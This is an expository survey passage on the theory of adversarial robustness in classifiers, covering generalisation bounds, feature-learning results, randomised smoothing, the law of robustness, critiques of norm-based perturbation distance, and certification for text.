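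An upper bound for deep networks took longer to find because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Proofs usually replace each network with a similar one from a finite list, but the two networks have different worst perturbations, so their worst-case losses occur at different inputs. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, solved this by comparing both networks at the same input. Suppose the worst-case losses of two networks on an example are 0.9 and 0.6. At the first network's worst input, its loss is 0.9 and the second network's loss is at most 0.6, so the losses differ there by at least 0.3. The same argument shows that, for any two networks, the ordinary losses at some allowed input differ by at least as much as the worst-case losses do.

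For Euclidean attacks, the resulting bound on R is of order

(B + ε) · h · √(l ln l) · M₁M₂⋯M_l / √n

for inputs of length up to B and a network with l layers, width h and Frobenius norms up to M₁, …, M_l. A lower bound shows that the product of norms is unavoidable for some datasets and activation functions.

With more than two classes, the theorem uses the output margin again. It divides the bound by a chosen value γ and counts every example whose output margin under attack is at most γ as a training error. The theorem therefore does not use the distance to the boundary, but it still needs a scale for the scores.

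The bounds exceed 10⁹ for VGG networks (a family of convolutional networks) trained on CIFAR-10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the formula only to look for causes of robust overfitting. One adversarially trained VGG network had a robust error of 0.02% on the training set and 58.92% on the test set. Across their experiments, the product of weight norms divided by the output margin was larger after adversarial training than after standard training. Stronger weight decay reduced the norms and the gap between training and test error, but also made the training examples harder to fit. These results are evidence that large weights correlate with poor robust generalisation, but they do not prove that one causes the other. Wei and Ma's bound with the all-layer margin can avoid the product of norms.

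### Training that reaches the best possible robust error

None of these bounds shows that training finds a good network, but *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) proves that it can for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The analysis keeps the weights close to their random starting values. In a wide network, small changes to many weights can add up to a substantial change in the score, while the score remains almost linear in the weights. This restores some of the simplicity of linear classifiers while still allowing a curved boundary.

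Their theorem covers general data distributions, including noisy labels, and a wide range of perturbation sets. With suitable settings, adversarial training brings the robust logistic loss on new data within a chosen tolerance a of the lowest value that any function can achieve. It has several conditions:

- At every step, an ideal attacker finds the worst perturbation of each training example.
- Training changes only the input weights and stops once they have moved a set distance.
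- Choosing that distance requires knowing R, the complexity of a network that is nearly optimal for the data.

In this proof, robustness to an attacker requires more data. Without an attacker, the required number of examples is of order R²/a², ignoring logarithmic factors. With a fixed attack size τ, the conditions on width and data together require on the order of τR¹⁰/a¹⁰ examples. Halving the tolerance a then requires about 1,000 times as many examples instead of four times as many, even if R stays the same.

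A low robust loss also doesn't guarantee a low robust error rate if the classifier splits the scores at zero. Li and Telgarsky show that a suitable threshold fixes this. For the logistic loss, the excess error is then at most about 1.22 times the square root of the excess loss, so a loss within 0.01 of the optimum gives an error rate within about 12 percentage points of the optimum.

The best possible robust error may itself be high, for example when the perturbation sets of the two classes overlap. The theorem also doesn't cover deep networks or training with approximate attacks such as projected gradient descent. Its bound gets worse as the network gets wider, whereas Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust. Staying close to the starting weights also prevents the hidden units from learning new features, a process many researchers consider central to deep learning.

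### Robust and non-robust features

Other theorists study which features the hidden units learn. In *Feature Purification* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li assume that each input combines a few features from a large dictionary, plus noise. They prove that standard training of a two-layer network gives each unit a useful main feature plus small amounts of many others, which they call a dense mixture. Adversarial training removes most of this mixture.

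Small weights on many features can together matter as much as a large weight on one. Suppose a unit's weight vector is one feature plus 0.01 times each of 9,999 other features, where all the features have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. An ordinary input that contains ten of the other features at strength 1 changes the unit's value by at most 0.1. But an attacker who adds a little of all 9,999 at once can change the value by about 1 with a perturbation of total length 1, which is as much as the main feature changes it at strength 1.

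*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) assumes that each class has a robust feature and a non-robust one. The paper tests which features a network has learned by checking whether it can classify an input that contains only one feature. With standard training, the network learns mainly the non-robust features, which give good ordinary accuracy, but a perturbation built from those features makes the network misclassify the input. With adversarial training, the network learns the robust features and achieves good robust accuracy on new data. Theorems about the weight-normalised margin have not established this kind of conclusion.

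An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports the idea that non-robust features carry real information. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, they trained a network only on adversarial examples. For instance, they labelled a picture of a bird "bicycle" after altering it so that another network classified it as a bicycle. The new network still classified ordinary images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help identify real bicycles.

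However, the theorems assume which features an attacker can overwrite. Nobody has a list of the robust and non-robust features of photographs, so the theorems cannot predict how robust a particular image classifier will be. The theorems also assume how strong each feature is relative to the attack, which supplies part of the information that a margin would otherwise provide.

The results also differ on the value of keeping a network's weights near their starting values. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, for their data, networks of moderate size whose weights stay near those values cannot be robust, however one trains them. This is compatible with Li and Telgarsky's theorem only if the width that theorem requires is enormous for such data.

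Li and Li (2025) apply the approach to robust overfitting. They argue that a network can withstand attacks on its training examples by memorising the area around each one. This can take far fewer weights than classifying new inputs robustly.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of locating a network's boundary by building a new classifier from the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and ask which class the network predicts most often. This is the smoothed classifier's answer. If the network predicts that class for a share q > ½ of noisy copies, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

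σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

changes the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so it is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.5 and a share of 99%, the certified radius is 1.16.

The proof applies to any network because it uses only the network's answers. Moving the input shifts its noisy copies, and a short shift can change the share of copies that receive a given answer only by a limited amount. The change is largest when the boundary between the two answers is flat, so the bound is exact for linear classifiers. For example, the input (2, 1) is at distance 2 from the boundary of the linear classifier with w = (3, 4). With σ = 1, about 97.7% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, and the formula also gives a distance of 2.

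The smoothed classifier therefore has a margin. When the input moves, σ · Φ⁻¹(q) changes by at most the distance moved, so it is a score with Lipschitz constant 1, like the scores of networks built to have a limited slope. The method does not need a margin for the original network, whose own boundary may be very close to the input.

In practice, one has to estimate q by sampling. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. More noise raises this limit but makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by only a third of a brightness step.

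Smoothing explains why a classifier that is stable under random noise can be made stable under attack, but not how training produces a network that is both accurate and stable under noise.

### The law of robustness

The law of robustness relates the smoothness of a fitted function to the number of weights. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with P weights that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order

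√(nd/P)

for inputs of length about 1 in d dimensions. The data must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at most inputs. Random points on a sphere have this property.

The proof starts from a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, which varies so little on such data that it fits n noisy labels with probability only about e^(−nd/L²). A network with P weights can represent roughly e^P distinguishable functions, so for one of them to fit the labels, P must be at least of order nd/L².

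If CIFAR-10 met these assumptions with its full 3,072 coordinates, nd would be about 154 million for 50,000 training images. A network with 50,000 weights would need a Lipschitz constant of about 55, while one with 154 million weights could have a constant of about 1. When the labels are +1 and −1 and the fit is close, every training example has an output margin of about 1. The distance within which its predicted label is guaranteed not to change is then about 0.02 for the smaller network and 1 for the larger one.

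The law limits the certificates that a small network can get from its Lipschitz constant. It does not set the same limit on the distance, which can be much larger than the certificate, and it does not show that training a large network produces a smooth one.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, studied this for squared loss and labels with noise variance σ². They proved that robust test loss exceeds robust training loss by at least

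σ² − (√(ordinary training loss) + Lρ)²

where ρ is the attack size. No function can have a test loss below σ², and an attack moves the score by at most Lρ, which limits the robust training loss. If σ² is 0.25 and the function fits the training labels perfectly, the gap is at least 0.24 when Lρ is 0.1 and at least 0.09 when Lρ is 0.4.

The guaranteed gap is largest when there is no attack, so it measures noise fitting rather than vulnerability. More and colleagues used this gap to derive lower bounds on L. For the set of all smooth functions, the bound is of order n^(1/d), the same order that Wu and colleagues proved in 2023 for arbitrary bounded data. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 coordinates, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this growth has almost no practical effect.

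For functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on the attack size. For fixed ρ and very large n, it approaches (σ − √(training loss))/ρ, the slope at which the guaranteed gap disappears. Getting close to this limit also requires an enormous number of examples when d is large. Neither bound includes the number of weights, so how network size relates to robust generalisation remains an open question.

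### Whether distance is the right target

Critics of norm-based robustness object that the size of a perturbation does not determine whether the correct label should change. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) studies a dataset that illustrates this, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. A point on the inner sphere keeps its label if it moves to the opposite side, a distance of 2, but changes its label if it moves outward by 0.3.

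*Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that a network with an ellipsoidal boundary, trained on a million points, made no errors on 10 million test points, although most axes of the ellipsoid had the wrong length. Because of those wrong lengths, the network misclassified some points on the spheres themselves.

The following boundary in 500 dimensions shows how this can happen:

1.2 · (sum of the first 250 squared coordinates) + 0.4 · (sum of the other 250) = 1

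To separate the spheres in every direction, each coefficient would have to be between 0.59 and 1, and all 500 fall outside that range. But a random point has about half its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the left side is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one. Fewer than one random point in 10¹⁵ is misclassified.

An attacker can still find errors without leaving the inner sphere. The errors occur where the first 250 coordinates hold more than three quarters of the squared length, and a typical point on the inner sphere is only 0.26 from the nearest error. That point is about 0.105 from the decision boundary, not far below the 0.15 it would be if the boundary were a sphere halfway between the classes. Knowing the distance to the boundary is not enough to tell whether the inner sphere contains errors.

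Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if a classifier misclassifies a small fixed share of a sphere in d dimensions, a typical point on the sphere is within a distance of order 1/√d of an error. In 500 dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, that distance is about 0.1. Test error alone therefore limits robustness on these data, whichever definition of margin one uses. Nobody knows whether photographs have similar geometry.

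A classifier can also change its answer too rarely, keeping it even when the correct label changes. Jacobsen and colleagues showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that one can alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues found small changes to images that altered the class people saw but not the answer of networks trained or certified to be robust. A certificate guarantees that the network's answer stays the same within a given radius, so if the correct label changes within that radius, the network must be wrong somewhere inside it.

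Whether a perturbation changes what people see depends on more than its size. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks to design perturbations of Euclidean length up to 30. Two ImageNet images typically differ by about 130. The designed perturbations changed the category people reported after seeing an image for up to 0.8 seconds, while random perturbations of length 30 had no effect.

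One alternative is to measure distance as the person or process that sets the correct labels would. Wang, Gao and Qi (2017) call this person or process the oracle in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*. They define an adversarial example as an input that is close to the original in the oracle's features and has the same correct label, but gets a different answer from the classifier.

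Under this definition, a single unnecessary feature can remove all robustness. Suppose the correct label depends only on x₁ and a classifier uses the score x₁ + 0.01x₂. At (1, 0), its Euclidean margin is almost exactly 1, the same as for the score x₁. But lowering x₂ by more than 100 changes the predicted label, even though the oracle's distance between the two inputs is zero. The definition is hard to apply because nobody knows which features people use to compare images. Asking people to label perturbed images during training would be slow, and Gaziv and colleagues' experiment suggests that attackers can fool people too.

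Defenders of norm-based distance reply that robustness within a norm ball is a necessary minimum, because a classifier should not change its answer when the input changes in a way people can hardly see. This argument is sound as long as the allowed perturbations are too small to change the correct label. Current networks do not meet even this minimum on CIFAR-10. However, the argument only justifies requiring some minimum distance, not maximizing it.

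### Text and other discrete inputs

The definition of the input-space margin also applies to text, given a distance such as the number of words an attacker must replace or the number of characters they must insert, delete or replace. The margin is then a whole number. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) extended Lipschitz constants to such character edits for convolutional text classifiers, so that dividing an output margin by the constant gives a robustness certificate.

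The objection to fixed distances is even stronger for text. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while replacing many words with synonyms may leave it intact. Researchers therefore often certify text classifiers against substitutions from a fixed list of synonyms for each word, which defines a perturbation map rather than a distance.

Some programs have an oracle that can check a change directly. Wang and colleagues describe attacks on a malicious-PDF detector in which a virtual machine opens each altered file to test whether it still does harm. The attacker can change as much of the file as they like, as long as the harmful behaviour remains.
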